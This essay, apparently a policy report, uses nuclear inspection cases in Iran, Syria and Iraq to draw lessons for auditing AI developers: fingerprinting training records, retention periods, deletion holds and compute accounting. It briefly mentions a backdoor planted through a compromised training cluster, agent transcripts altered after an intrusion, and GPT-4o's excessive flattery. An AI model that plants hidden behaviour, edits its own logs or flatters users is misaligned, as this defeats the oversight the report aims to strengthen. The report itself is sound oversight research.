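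Exact matching is possible on a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh trained models in higher precision and shared some rounding decisions with the auditor. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model, GPT-2, had 117 million parameters. Leading developers now train models thousands of times larger, across many more chips.

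A company could already lodge fingerprints using only ordinary software. The tools for recomputing segments of a frontier model are much less ready. Scher and Thiergart note that partial re-running requires a data centre that both sides trust to protect the model, which they call "a tall order", and they expect most of the verification methods they review to need years of research. An evaluator drafting terms could leave the recomputation until the tools improve but ask for the fingerprints and saved files now, since later tools would have nothing to check without the files.

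### What a fingerprint does not prove

A matching fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer lodged it, but the contents may have been false from the start. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and plants a hidden behaviour in the model. The resulting checkpoint's fingerprint and paperwork are valid because both were made after the attack.

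One remedy is to fingerprint records sooner after the events they describe, and not to leave the recording to the people whose work is being recorded. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), engineers submit their model, data and settings to a training platform, which signs fingerprints (hashes) of them as it runs the job. A verifier can later compare any file with the signed list, so the engineers can't swap in another dataset undetected, though everyone still has to trust whoever runs the platform. Likewise, AI agents should not be able to write to their own logs. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found altered transcripts, and fingerprints taken promptly could have helped them establish when the changes were made.

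A record can also be accurate but incomplete. If a developer carries out two training runs and submits fingerprints for only one, the files it hands over can still be accurate. Numbering every run and log entry helps, especially if each entry includes the hash of the one before it, because removing an entry from the middle then breaks the chain. But these measures don't reveal a run that was never logged.

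Auditors need a total from another source to find that kind of omission. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did and shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation. If a data centre had 900,000 chip-days available and its records account for 840,000, the auditor can ask about the other 60,000. Idle or broken chips may explain part of the gap. Power readings would help if they came from a source other than the company.

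A developer might also submit fingerprints for several versions of a record and later reveal only the version that looks best. The outsider can prevent this by accepting only one fingerprint per numbered run, on a fixed schedule, and asking the developer to explain any fingerprint whose record it never reveals.

### Who should hold the copy

The Iranian arrangement could reveal tampering with the records, but it couldn't prevent them from being lost or Iran from refusing to hand them over. The same is true when a company keeps its own files and gives an outside party only their digital fingerprints. The table compares three ways of dividing control of the records.

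| Arrangement | If the company deletes its file | If the company refuses access |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the file; an outsider keeps the fingerprint | The contents are gone, though the outsider can prove that a file existed | The inspector sees nothing |
| An outsider keeps an encrypted copy; the company keeps the key | The copy survives | The inspector has a copy but can't read it |
| One outsider keeps an encrypted copy; another keeps the key | The copy survives | The inspector can read it once the agreed conditions are met |

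The third arrangement protects the evidence best but requires the company to give up the most. It suits a small set of important files, such as the transcripts of an agent with internet access. Few companies would send an outsider complete copies of an unreleased model. They could instead keep the encrypted model file on their own premises and give an outsider part of the key, so that neither can open it alone. This would make the file harder to steal but increase the risk of losing it.

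### What to keep, and for how long

A retention period should cover the time it takes someone to notice a problem and then stop deletion. If outsiders might take six months to trace an intrusion to a company's agent, and stopping deletion takes another two weeks, the company needs to keep its logs for at least six and a half months. The periods suggested below are for a developer of large models, and are longest for records that are small or hard to recreate.

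| Record | Suggested minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, run numbers and a log of deletions | Permanently | They take up almost no space |
| System prompts, settings, software versions and changes to training | While the model is in use, plus five years | They are small and often explain an incident |
| Final weights of each model put to serious use, including internal use | The same | An investigator can test the actual model again |
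| Transcripts and action logs of the company's own agents | One year | Victims may notice damage late |
| Training checkpoints | All of them until an auditor draws a sample; then the sample and every hundredth checkpoint | Keeping everything is expensive |
| Customers' conversations | One to six months, with longer periods for high-risk agents | Privacy weighs more heavily |

Two incidents discussed by Ezell and colleagues show why the second row matters. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The following month xAI's chatbot Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after somebody modified its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. A dated list of changes fits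 in a small file, and without one an investigator would have to guess which version of the system each person had used.

Keeping every hundredth checkpoint is a compromise that, in the earlier example, cuts storage from 120 petabytes to about 1.2. An investigator could recompute a particular stretch of training from the last checkpoint saved before it, repeating up to 1% of the run, but only if the company also kept the data and software.

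### Who can order a hold

A court can order a company to stop deleting records, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025, and a regulator can do the same if a law gives it that power. In American civil cases, a company must also preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. An outside evaluator generally can't require a company to keep records unless its contract grants that power, and logs kept for only 30 days may be gone by the time it persuades a court or regulator to act.

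The contract should therefore name the people who can order a hold on deletion and the employee who must carry it out, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Some events should trigger a hold automatically, such as a report from a victim or an alarm from the company's own monitoring. The company would stop scheduled deletion within an hour, then send the auditor a list of the affected files with their fingerprints.

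Holds also need an expiry date. A limit of, for example, 30 days, renewable only by an independent person, gives the auditor time to look and keeps a vague suspicion from leading to permanent storage. The order should specify particular models, dates or accounts wherever possible, to limit storage costs and, above all, the intrusion on people unconnected to the question.

Privacy is the strongest objection to long retention. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and the 2025 order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete. Companies can reduce the harm by separating names from transcripts and logging every time someone opens a retained file. They could also keep an agent's commands longer than the customer's messages, although investigators sometimes need those messages to tell a malicious instruction from a malfunction.

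Security is also a reason to keep fewer records. Every saved checkpoint is another copy of the model that could be stolen, and one from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Transcripts can contain passwords or working methods of attack. Old copies should be encrypted and kept offline, away from the systems that agents and most employees use. Encryption also makes it easier to delete copies on time, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, wherever it is. A hold on deletion therefore has to cover the keys as well as the files.

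## Inspecting a site that has been cleaned

When a government rebuilds or razes a site before inspectors arrive, the inspectors have to rely on evidence the government missed or other people kept. Most of the public examples come from Iran and Syria. At the sites they eventually reached there, inspectors could often tell that something had happened despite the cleaning, but often not how much or for what purpose.

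| Site | Exposure or request | Entry | What changed in between | What inspectors found | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | February 2003: the IAEA asks to visit and take samples | March to May 2003; samples in August | Iran removed walls and repainted | Enriched uranium particles that did not match Iran's declarations | Where all the particles came from |
| Lavizan-Shian, Iran | May 2003: an opposition group names the site. 22 June 2004: the IAEA asks for access | 28 June 2004 | Iran razed the buildings and took away topsoil | Nothing in the first soil results; uranium on equipment once kept there | What the work was, until about 2022 |
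| Parchin, Iran | February 2012: the IAEA asks for access | September 2015 | Iran refurbished the main building, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground | No test chamber; two particles of processed uranium | Whether Iran tested bomb components there |
| Turquzabad, Iran | September 2018: Israel names the site | 2019 | Iran removed the containers stored there | Particles of processed uranium | Exactly what the containers held, and where it went |
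| Mojdeh, Iran | June 2025: Israel bombs the site | No reported visit | Iran razed and cleared damaged buildings | Nothing so far | What work the buildings housed |
| Dair Alzour, Syria | September 2007: Israel bombs the site. April 2008: the IAEA hears that it was a reactor | June 2008 | Syria removed equipment and buried the rest | Particles of processed uranium, graphite and steel | How much fuel Syria had, and where it was |

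### How swipe sampling works

The IAEA's main tool at a cleaned site is a cotton cloth about 10 cm square. An inspector puts on fresh gloves, wipes a surface such as a ventilation duct or the top of a door frame, and seals the cloth in two bags. Laboratories then search the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. They can measure the proportion of each isotope in a single particle with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 36% must contain enriched uranium.

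This works because nuclear processes release a lot of very fine dust. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, reacts with moisture in the air when it leaks and forms solid particles that settle on nearby surfaces. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, which is enough to measure. One gram of uranium could form 200 billion such particles. If a cleaning crew removed 99.9999% of them, around 200,000 would remain.

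The same arithmetic explains why inspectors can infer little from particles about the quantity of material. One leaking valve can leave more dust than months of careful work, and the number of particles on a cloth also depends on how well the crew cleaned and where the inspector wiped.

Uranium particles are also much harder to date than North Korea's plutonium was. Analysts date uranium by measuring how much of its uranium-234 has decayed into thorium-230, but uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years. After 20 years, the particle described above would contain only about 40 atoms of thorium-230 if it were natural uranium. Analysts can date larger pieces of uranium, but a cleaned building seldom contains any.

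Inspectors also can't tell from particles what the uranium was meant for. In 2003 Iran first said that it planned to make uranium metal for radiation shielding, then admitted that it also wanted the metal for laser enrichment, and a particle of the metal would have looked the same in either case.

Particles also travel on tools, packaging and clothes, so investigators have to check whether those found at a site came from elsewhere. When the IAEA found depleted uranium at a Tehran research reactor, Iran suggested it had come from shielded containers sent from abroad. The agency compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers and concluded that Iran could be right. Inspectors visited another site, Marivan, in 2020, and Iran attributed uranium contamination there to a mine and laboratory that another state had once run. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA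 Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* reports that the agency called this explanation "possible" and had no further questions.

### Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 Iranian officials told the IAEA that Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, had made centrifuge parts, but that nobody had used nuclear material there. The agency asked to visit and take samples. Iran at first declined, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports that year with the same title. Iran considered such visits and samples obligatory only under an additional protocol, which it had not yet accepted. It had some legal ground for this, because a state doesn't have to declare a workshop that only makes centrifuge parts.

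Iran opened part of the workshop in March but kept one building closed, saying it was a store and no keys were available. It opened the whole workshop in May but again refused to allow sampling in July. When inspectors took samples in August, they found that Iran had removed walls and repainted much of the complex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran said it was converting the workshop from a store into a laboratory. The IAEA warned in its August report that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

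The cloths nevertheless picked up particles of both low and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stock. The agency gave Iran the results on 16 September. Five weeks later, shortly before a deadline set by the IAEA's board, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride.

The best clue to the quantity came in March, when inspectors noticed that a small cylinder of imported uranium hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg of gas had leaked through faulty valves on two cylinders, and later suggested that summer heat had contributed. According to the IAEA's November report, Iran eventually admitted that it had used the missing gas in the tests at Kalaye. The agency's centrifuge experts had meanwhile concluded that Iran could not have developed its machines to the level they saw without testing them with the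 gas.

Iran attributed the enriched particles to secondhand centrifuge parts bought abroad. To check this, the IAEA needed to sample the old centrifuges, but Iran said in early October that it had scrapped them. At the end of the month, Iran presented the machines, which it had stored elsewhere in Tehran. The Arms Control Association reported in 2004 that some particles at Kalaye contained 36% uranium-235 and probably had not come from the imported parts. But in September 2005, the IAEA reported that its results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles.

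The samples therefore helped expose a false declaration, even though most of the highly enriched uranium on them probably came from another country's enrichment plant. Anyone who took them in 2003 as proof that Iran was making highly enriched uranium would probably have been wrong.

### Lavizan-Shian

In May 2003 an Iranian opposition group said that a defence ministry centre at Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, was researching biological weapons. It later emerged that the site had received a whole-body counter, a device that measures radioactivity inside a person. Iran Watch notes that the counter is not direct evidence of nuclear weapons work. But it gave the IAEA a reason to ask what people there had been exposed to.

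Iran then demolished the site. Officials said the ministry had returned the land to the city after a dispute, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The IAEA (2004) asked for access on 22 June 2004 and visited six days later. *IAEA Says Disputed Iranian Site Housed Military Research* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, praised Iran for letting inspectors in promptly, although the buildings and topsoil were gone. The six-day wait did little harm because Iran had already had more than a year to clear the site after it was exposed.

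Diplomats said the first soil samples contained no trace of nuclear material, according to Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site*. But some of the equipment had survived, including two whole-body counters and a trailer that Iran showed inspectors. Arms Control Wonk also describes uranium particles on vacuum equipment that had once been at the site. *Iran Defies the IAEA* (2020) says that when the IAEA reopened the question in 2019, the site had been razed so extensively that another visit was not worthwhile.

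The IAEA nevertheless learned more about the site after Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018 and Israel shared it with the agency. In 2022 the agency concluded that Iran should have declared work with uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian. Its 2025 assessment, quoted in MyIndMakers' *Iran conducted undeclared nuclear activities at three secret sites*, describes Iran using a uranium metal disc at least twice in 2003 to make explosively driven neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Inspectors could not have learned that purpose from the soil samples, even if the samples had contained uranium.

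### Parchin

The dispute at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, was over a large steel cylinder. The IAEA had information that Iran installed it in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder would have contained the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives, enough to test how the core of a bomb compresses. The work had reportedly stopped in late 2003, so the evidence was eight years old when the agency asked for access in February 2012.

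Inspectors waited about 1,300 days for access, compared with the 24 days that the 2015 deal set for later disputes. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that satellite images from the intervening period appeared to show workers covering the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of its roof. The images also appeared to show large amounts of liquid running out of the building, and workers demolishing five other structures and scraping the surrounding ground.

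Iranian staff took the samples in September 2015. The inspectors directed them but were not physically present, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said that this had not compromised the integrity of the process, and the agency reported that it had confirmed where the samples came from and kept custody of them. The arrangement protected a military site from outsiders, but made it harder for inspectors to notice something unexpected, such as an old pipe behind new plaster, and decide to sample it.

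Amano visited the building on 20 September and saw no cylinder, but he did see recent refurbishment, an unusual floor and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no explosive compounds or their ingredients. The samples did contain two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium. The IAEA considered that too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there. Some American officials, however, thought the particles were probably left over from weapons work, according to FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from a think tank critical of the nuclear deal.

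The agency's argument was stronger, since two stray particles can reach a building in many ways. But finding no uranium would not have cleared Parchin either, because such tests can use other dense materials in place of the bomb's core.

Satellite images were more useful than the samples. In October 2015 Iran produced an aerial photograph to dispute the IAEA's images, so the agency obtained new images from other sources. The new images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder was at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that Iran's work there since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification. It could not establish whether Iran had carried out the suspected tests.

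### Turquzabad and Mojdeh

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Iran had known since at least April that Israel had its archive, so it had months to guess which places might be exposed. It removed the containers from the warehouse in 2018.

The IAEA found particles of processed uranium in samples from Turquzabad in 2019 and from two older sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020 (IAEA, 2025). It later assessed that Iran had used Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The agency could not determine which, although a few contaminated machines would matter much less than a stock of uranium. The Jerusalem Post reported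 that nobody outside Iran knew where the contents had gone.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that Iran never gave a technically credible explanation for the uranium at Turquzabad. In a reply circulated by the IAEA, Iran said its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or a "malicious act" was involved in contaminating the sites.

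The most recent case is Mojdeh, a site beside a university in northern Tehran. The IAEA's 2015 assessment cites information that the head of Iran's former weapons programme had later based a new defence research organisation there. Israel bombed the site twice on 18 June 2025. Satellite images show workers beginning to clear debris on 3 July. By 19 August they had razed and cleared a building linked to the Institute of Applied Physics, a workshop, and a building that may have housed a group under American sanctions.

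Based on the images, the Institute for Science and International Security interprets this as an effort to remove evidence of nuclear weapons research before inspectors can look for it. No inspector has confirmed that interpretation, and Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons. Landay (2025), in *Clean-up of Iran site likely to erase any evidence of nuclear work*, reports that Iran's mission to the United Nations did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Clearing bombed buildings in a capital city is also ordinary, and the images can't show whether anyone saved samples or equipment first.

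Inspectors may have to wait a long time to find out. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran told the agency on 20 November that it considered the agreement terminated, according to the IAEA (2026).

### Dair Alzour, from 2007 to 2026

Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria cleared the remains within seven weeks, but nobody told the IAEA that the building might have been a reactor until April 2008, about six months after the clearing ended. In its May 2011 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, the IAEA regretted both the late information and the use of force before inspectors could establish the facts. The governments that suspected a violation caused much of the delay.

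Syria admitted inspectors in June 2008. It said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles and that it had removed equipment that still worked. Satellite pictures showed that workers had covered parts of the ruin while they recovered equipment, then demolished and buried the rest.

The samples contained a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium, as well as graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA considered this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution, but could not determine their origin. The graphite could have come from a reactor core, which needs very pure graphite, but the particles were too small to test for purity. The steel was suitable for a reactor but also had other uses.

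Most of the case for a reactor came from evidence that Syria could not remove. Two governments supplied pictures taken just after the bombing, when the inside of the building was exposed. The pictures showed what looked like a central hall, a round radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The IAEA bought a radar image from another source and found it consistent with these pictures. The agency used photographs of the reactor vessel and other information to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels and could produce at least 25 megawatts of heat.

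Satellite images also contradicted Syria's account of the site's water pumps. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian treatment plant about 5 km away, but it connected them to the plant only after the bombing. Before then, pipes ran from the river to the building that was bombed and back to the river.

The purchase records were suspicious but less conclusive. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. After the bombing, the buyer stopped the remaining deliveries.

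The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof is not possible in such cases and that it has to draw reasonable inferences. Syria had not let the agency visit three other locations that might have been connected with the building, and the agency did not have enough information to assess them. It still could not assess them the following year (IAEA 2012).

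Inspectors got much further with a similar trace, unexplained uranium particles found in 2008 and 2009 at a small declared research reactor near Damascus. Syria's first explanations did not match the samples, but in November 2009 it said that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it. In April 2011 inspectors visited the plant that had supplied the raw material, took samples and arranged to question researchers. The results were consistent with Syria's new account. With the building intact and people available to talk, the agency could establish roughly how much material was involved and what had happened to it.

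After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government signed an agreement giving the IAEA access to Dair Alzour and other sites. On 17 July 2026, the new government wrote to the agency to disclose nuclear material that its predecessor had hidden. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, visited in August. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* reports that he and his team saw "several tons of natural uranium metal" at an undeclared location outside Damascus and large quantities of graphite at another. Grossi said the graphite was related to past activities at Dair Alzour. Two Israeli officials told Axios that the nuclear material at one of the sites had also been part of the reactor project.

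The discovery fits the 2011 conclusion well, since a reactor of the suspected type runs on natural uranium metal and has a graphite core. The particles from 2008 could have come from a few grams of uranium or from tonnes of it. North Korea's similar reactor takes about 50 tonnes, but the quantity in Syria is still uncertain, and inspectors have yet to complete a full inventory there. They may learn more from the debris, because crews are now excavating the reactor site in coordination with the IAEA.

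### What filled the gaps

In each case that inspectors partly solved, they relied on evidence that the cleaning crew could not reach. This evidence has its own weaknesses, so the IAEA looked for agreement between independent sources.

Purchase records show what a buyer wanted and when, but many of the goods have ordinary uses. Iran confirmed that it had asked about buying a high-speed camera that the IAEA thought relevant to weapons work. Iran said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that the purchase never took place, and the agency made no further progress on the question.

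Images are good evidence of when a building changed and how large it was, but they seldom show what happened inside. Interior pictures of Dair Alzour existed only because somebody had photographed the reactor vessel and a bomb later exposed the inside of the building.

Informants can direct inspectors to a place they would otherwise miss, though their details may be wrong. The opposition group that named Lavizan-Shian associated it with biological weapons, not nuclear ones. A defection may also prompt a government to release documents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq led inspectors to boxes of weapons documents at a chicken farm and said he had hidden them there.

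Documents can explain purpose better than any other source. The Jerusalem Post cites David Albright's account of how the operators at Varamin sorted containers before they left the site, which inspectors could not have worked out from dust samples. The operators considered five containers essential and eight non-essential. One of the essential containers, in the highest category of contamination, held small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride.

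According to the IAEA's information, when Iran halted its weapons programme in late 2003, staff cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces but kept full records of their work. Anyone who wants to restart a project has a reason to keep its records, even while destroying other evidence. The archive came from Israel, which had an interest in the case, but inspectors could test some of its leads, and the uranium particles they found at undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 supported it.

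An inspection agreement can cover equipment that has left the site. Inspectors found uranium on vacuum equipment from Lavizan-Shian when the soil there showed none, and centrifuges from Kalaye that had supposedly been scrapped were in storage. Access terms for an AI company should likewise cover retired servers, staff laptops and rented machines, wherever they are now. A new government can reveal the most, as Syria's did, but people drafting an agreement can't plan for a change of government.

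These cases probably make cleanup look less effective than it is. They are known because outsiders had already noticed the sites and kept looking for years. A site cleaned before anyone noticed it would not appear in the table. In October 2003, inspectors followed up press reports of enrichment at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in Tehran. They visited three locations, saw no enrichment-related work, and took samples. Inspectors on such a visit would see the same thing whether the reports were false or someone had cleaned up thoroughly.

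## Weighing delay, refusal and missing evidence

Inspectors who arrive late and find nothing still have to report what their visit established. They can go wrong by treating a clean result as proof of innocence or a cleanup as proof of guilt. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps them avoid both mistakes.

### What a clean result is worth

To use the rule, inspectors estimate how likely the evidence would be if the party had broken the rules, and how likely it would be if the party hadn't. The ratio of these two figures determines how far they should change their minds:

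odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty / chance of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20% chance that a site was used for a violation. They think a guilty party would clean the site before a visit 80% of the time, and an innocent one 30% of the time, perhaps because it was renovating. If they visit after a cleanup, they expect to find nothing at 70% of guilty sites and 98% of innocent ones, with false alarms at the other 2% of innocent sites. If they could visit before any cleanup, they would find nothing at only 10% of guilty sites.

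The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 such sites.

| What inspectors know | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The party cleaned the site | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| The party cleaned the site, and inspectors then found nothing | 112 | 235 | 32% |
| Inspectors visited promptly and found nothing | 20 | 784 | 2.5% |

A prompt visit that found nothing would nearly have cleared the party, but the late visit leaves it under more suspicion than before, even though the inspectors found nothing then either. This also harms an innocent party, because by renovating at the wrong moment it has lost its best chance to clear itself.

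The delay matters much less if the inspectors find something. After a cleanup, they would find traces at 48 of the 160 guilty sites and get false alarms at about 5 of the 240 innocent ones, so a site with a positive result would be about 91% likely to be guilty, compared with 92% after a prompt visit. A late inspection can still produce strong evidence of a violation, but it does so less often, and finding nothing is weak evidence that there was none.

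The answer depends heavily on how often innocent parties clean up.

| Chance that an innocent party would clean the site | Chance of guilt after a cleanup | After a cleanup and a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 59% |
| 30% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 25% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% |

*All other figures are the same as in the first example.*

In the last row, innocent and guilty parties are equally likely to clean up, so a cleanup gives inspectors no reason to change their estimate. Clearing bombed buildings in a city, as Iran did at Mojdeh, belongs near the bottom of this table, while scraping the ground around a building after inspectors have asked to see it, as satellite images suggest happened at Parchin, belongs nearer the top. Inspectors can improve their estimate by checking whether the work was planned before the request, went further than its stated purpose required, and resembles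 work the same party does at sites nobody suspects.

People who start with different levels of suspicion can reason correctly from the same inspection and still end with different levels. With the original figures, someone who began at 5% would reach 9% after the cleanup and the clean result, and someone who began at 50% would reach 66%.

### How Iraq lost the means to prove its case

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and, according to Kelley, covered only activities that the IAEA had inspected before the war.

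In June inspectors asked to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. Iraq kept them out for three days, and by the time they got in, the large objects they had seen from outside were gone. On 28 June they found the equipment at another site, near Fallujah, as a convoy was driving it away. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors had already taken photographs. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. Iraq admitted its enrichment work in early July.

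That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of the chemical weapons and missiles it had failed to declare. It told the United Nations only in March 1992. It didn't admit to having had biological weapons until 1995, and it said it had destroyed those in 1991 too. Hiding the weapons had been a violation, and so was destroying them without inspectors present. The destruction also removed the best proof that Iraq no longer had them.

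Inspectors were also responsible for some lost evidence. Kelley writes that they expected to have as little as 90 days in Iraq and feared being stopped before they could make the nuclear equipment harmless. In their hurry they destroyed centrifuge rotors before anyone had fully examined them, so nobody could later trace how Iraq's designs had developed.

### How governments read the gaps in 2002 and 2003

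Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. A new United Nations body, UNMOVIC, handled the chemical, biological and missile inspections. Its head was Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during the dispute with North Korea.

Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped 13,000. UNMOVIC therefore treated 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, as unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and poured it away in 1991, but had no convincing evidence that it had done so.

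These figures measured a gap in the accounts. The bombs might have been in a bunker, but Iraq might also have dropped them without recording it, lost them or destroyed them. Blix told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", although he couldn't rule out that they did.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They acknowledged having little specific information about the chemical stockpile but still put it at between 100 and 500 tonnes. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated that range to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and said that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for "even one teaspoonful" of its anthrax.

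Powell also treated cleanups as evidence, showing satellite images of a site at al-Musayyib where, he said, Iraqis had removed the topsoil to hide traces of chemical weapons. Blix commented on a different site in the presentation, a munitions depot that Iraq had declared, and said the movements in the pictures could just as easily have been routine as an attempt to hide banned weapons. In the terms of the earlier example, he thought the evidence was about equally likely whether Iraq was guilty or innocent, so it should not have changed anyone's mind.

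In early 2003, Iraq tried to prove that it had destroyed biological and chemical weapons in 1991. It dug up the remains of bombs that it said it had filled with biological agents and blown up. Counting those that earlier inspectors had found, UNMOVIC could account for 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq had declared destroyed at the site. Iraq also proposed testing the soil where it had dumped anthrax and the nerve agent VX. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that soil tests could show how much Iraq had dumped 12 years earlier, and still wanted documents and testimony from the staff involved.

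### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching the country, questioning officials and reading captured documents. In its main report, published in autumn 2004, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed, and concluded that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had also ended in 1991. It said Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

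The group was less certain about biological weapons. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining stocks in 1991 and 1992, but it couldn't document that all of them were gone. Nobody had made a record at the time, and even unlimited access after a military victory could not fully make up for that.

In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. All had been made before 1991, and many were corroded. Iraq's accounts had been wrong about some of them, but they were not the active arsenal that Powell had described.

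Analysts had underestimated how often a government without such an arsenal might behave as if it had one. The survey group found that Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons. Some of his officials had their own reasons to keep quiet. According to the group, staff of the biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of a presidential palace and were too frightened to tell the regime. Iraq's earlier deceptions made suspicion reasonable, but a gap in its records didn't always mean that it was hiding a weapon.

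The nuclear inspectors reached the right answer before the war, despite Iraq's history of deception. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His inspectors had a better chance of finding such a programme, if it existed, than other inspectors had of finding a few tonnes of chemical agent, which could have been almost anywhere. Enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large plants and leaves lasting traces, and the agency had held key Iraqi documents since raids on two buildings in September 1991. Kelley adds that samples from Iraq's waterways helped to show that it was not secretly producing plutonium. A clean result was therefore stronger evidence in the nuclear case, closer to one from the prompt visit in the example.

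Positive results could mislead inspectors too. Kelley reports that several environmental samples from Iraq appeared to show banned nuclear activities and were used to accuse Iraq. The IAEA had contaminated the samples itself, and later developed strict procedures to prevent this. In the earlier example, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% would cut the chance of guilt after a positive late result from 91% to 67%.

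### How the IAEA checked South Africa's uranium

South Africa had also destroyed its weapons without inspectors present, along with most of the weapons programme's documents. But the uranium from the bombs still existed, as did operating and accounting records from the pilot plant near Pretoria that had enriched it. A 1995 article in the *IAEA Bulletin* by three agency officials, Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, describes how the agency used those records.

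The inspectors wanted to know whether South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared. An enrichment plant doesn't create uranium-235 but only separates it, so over the plant's lifetime:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftover uranium + losses

If the records show how much material went into the plant, and inspectors can measure the product and the leftovers, any hidden product should appear as a shortage. Inspectors also needed the plant's operating history to judge how much it could have made. The plant had been shut for long periods between 1979 and 1981 after a chemical reaction inside it, so an estimate based on continuous operation would have been too high.

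The weak point of this method is the leftover uranium, because there is so much of it. At a hypothetical plant with 500 tonnes left over, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured share of uranium-235 would throw the balance off by 50 kg of uranium-235, which is two of the IAEA's significant quantities. The agency faced this difficulty in South Africa, where its first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. It needed further work with the operators before it could conclude that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed in.

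"Consistent" meant that measurement error and losses could explain any remaining difference, so the balance alone could not rule out a small hidden amount. Some uranium was stuck in filters or mixed into drums of waste. Kelley says that inspectors were still characterising some of the highly enriched waste in 2012, but regarded this as an accounting problem rather than a sign that the weapons programme might return.

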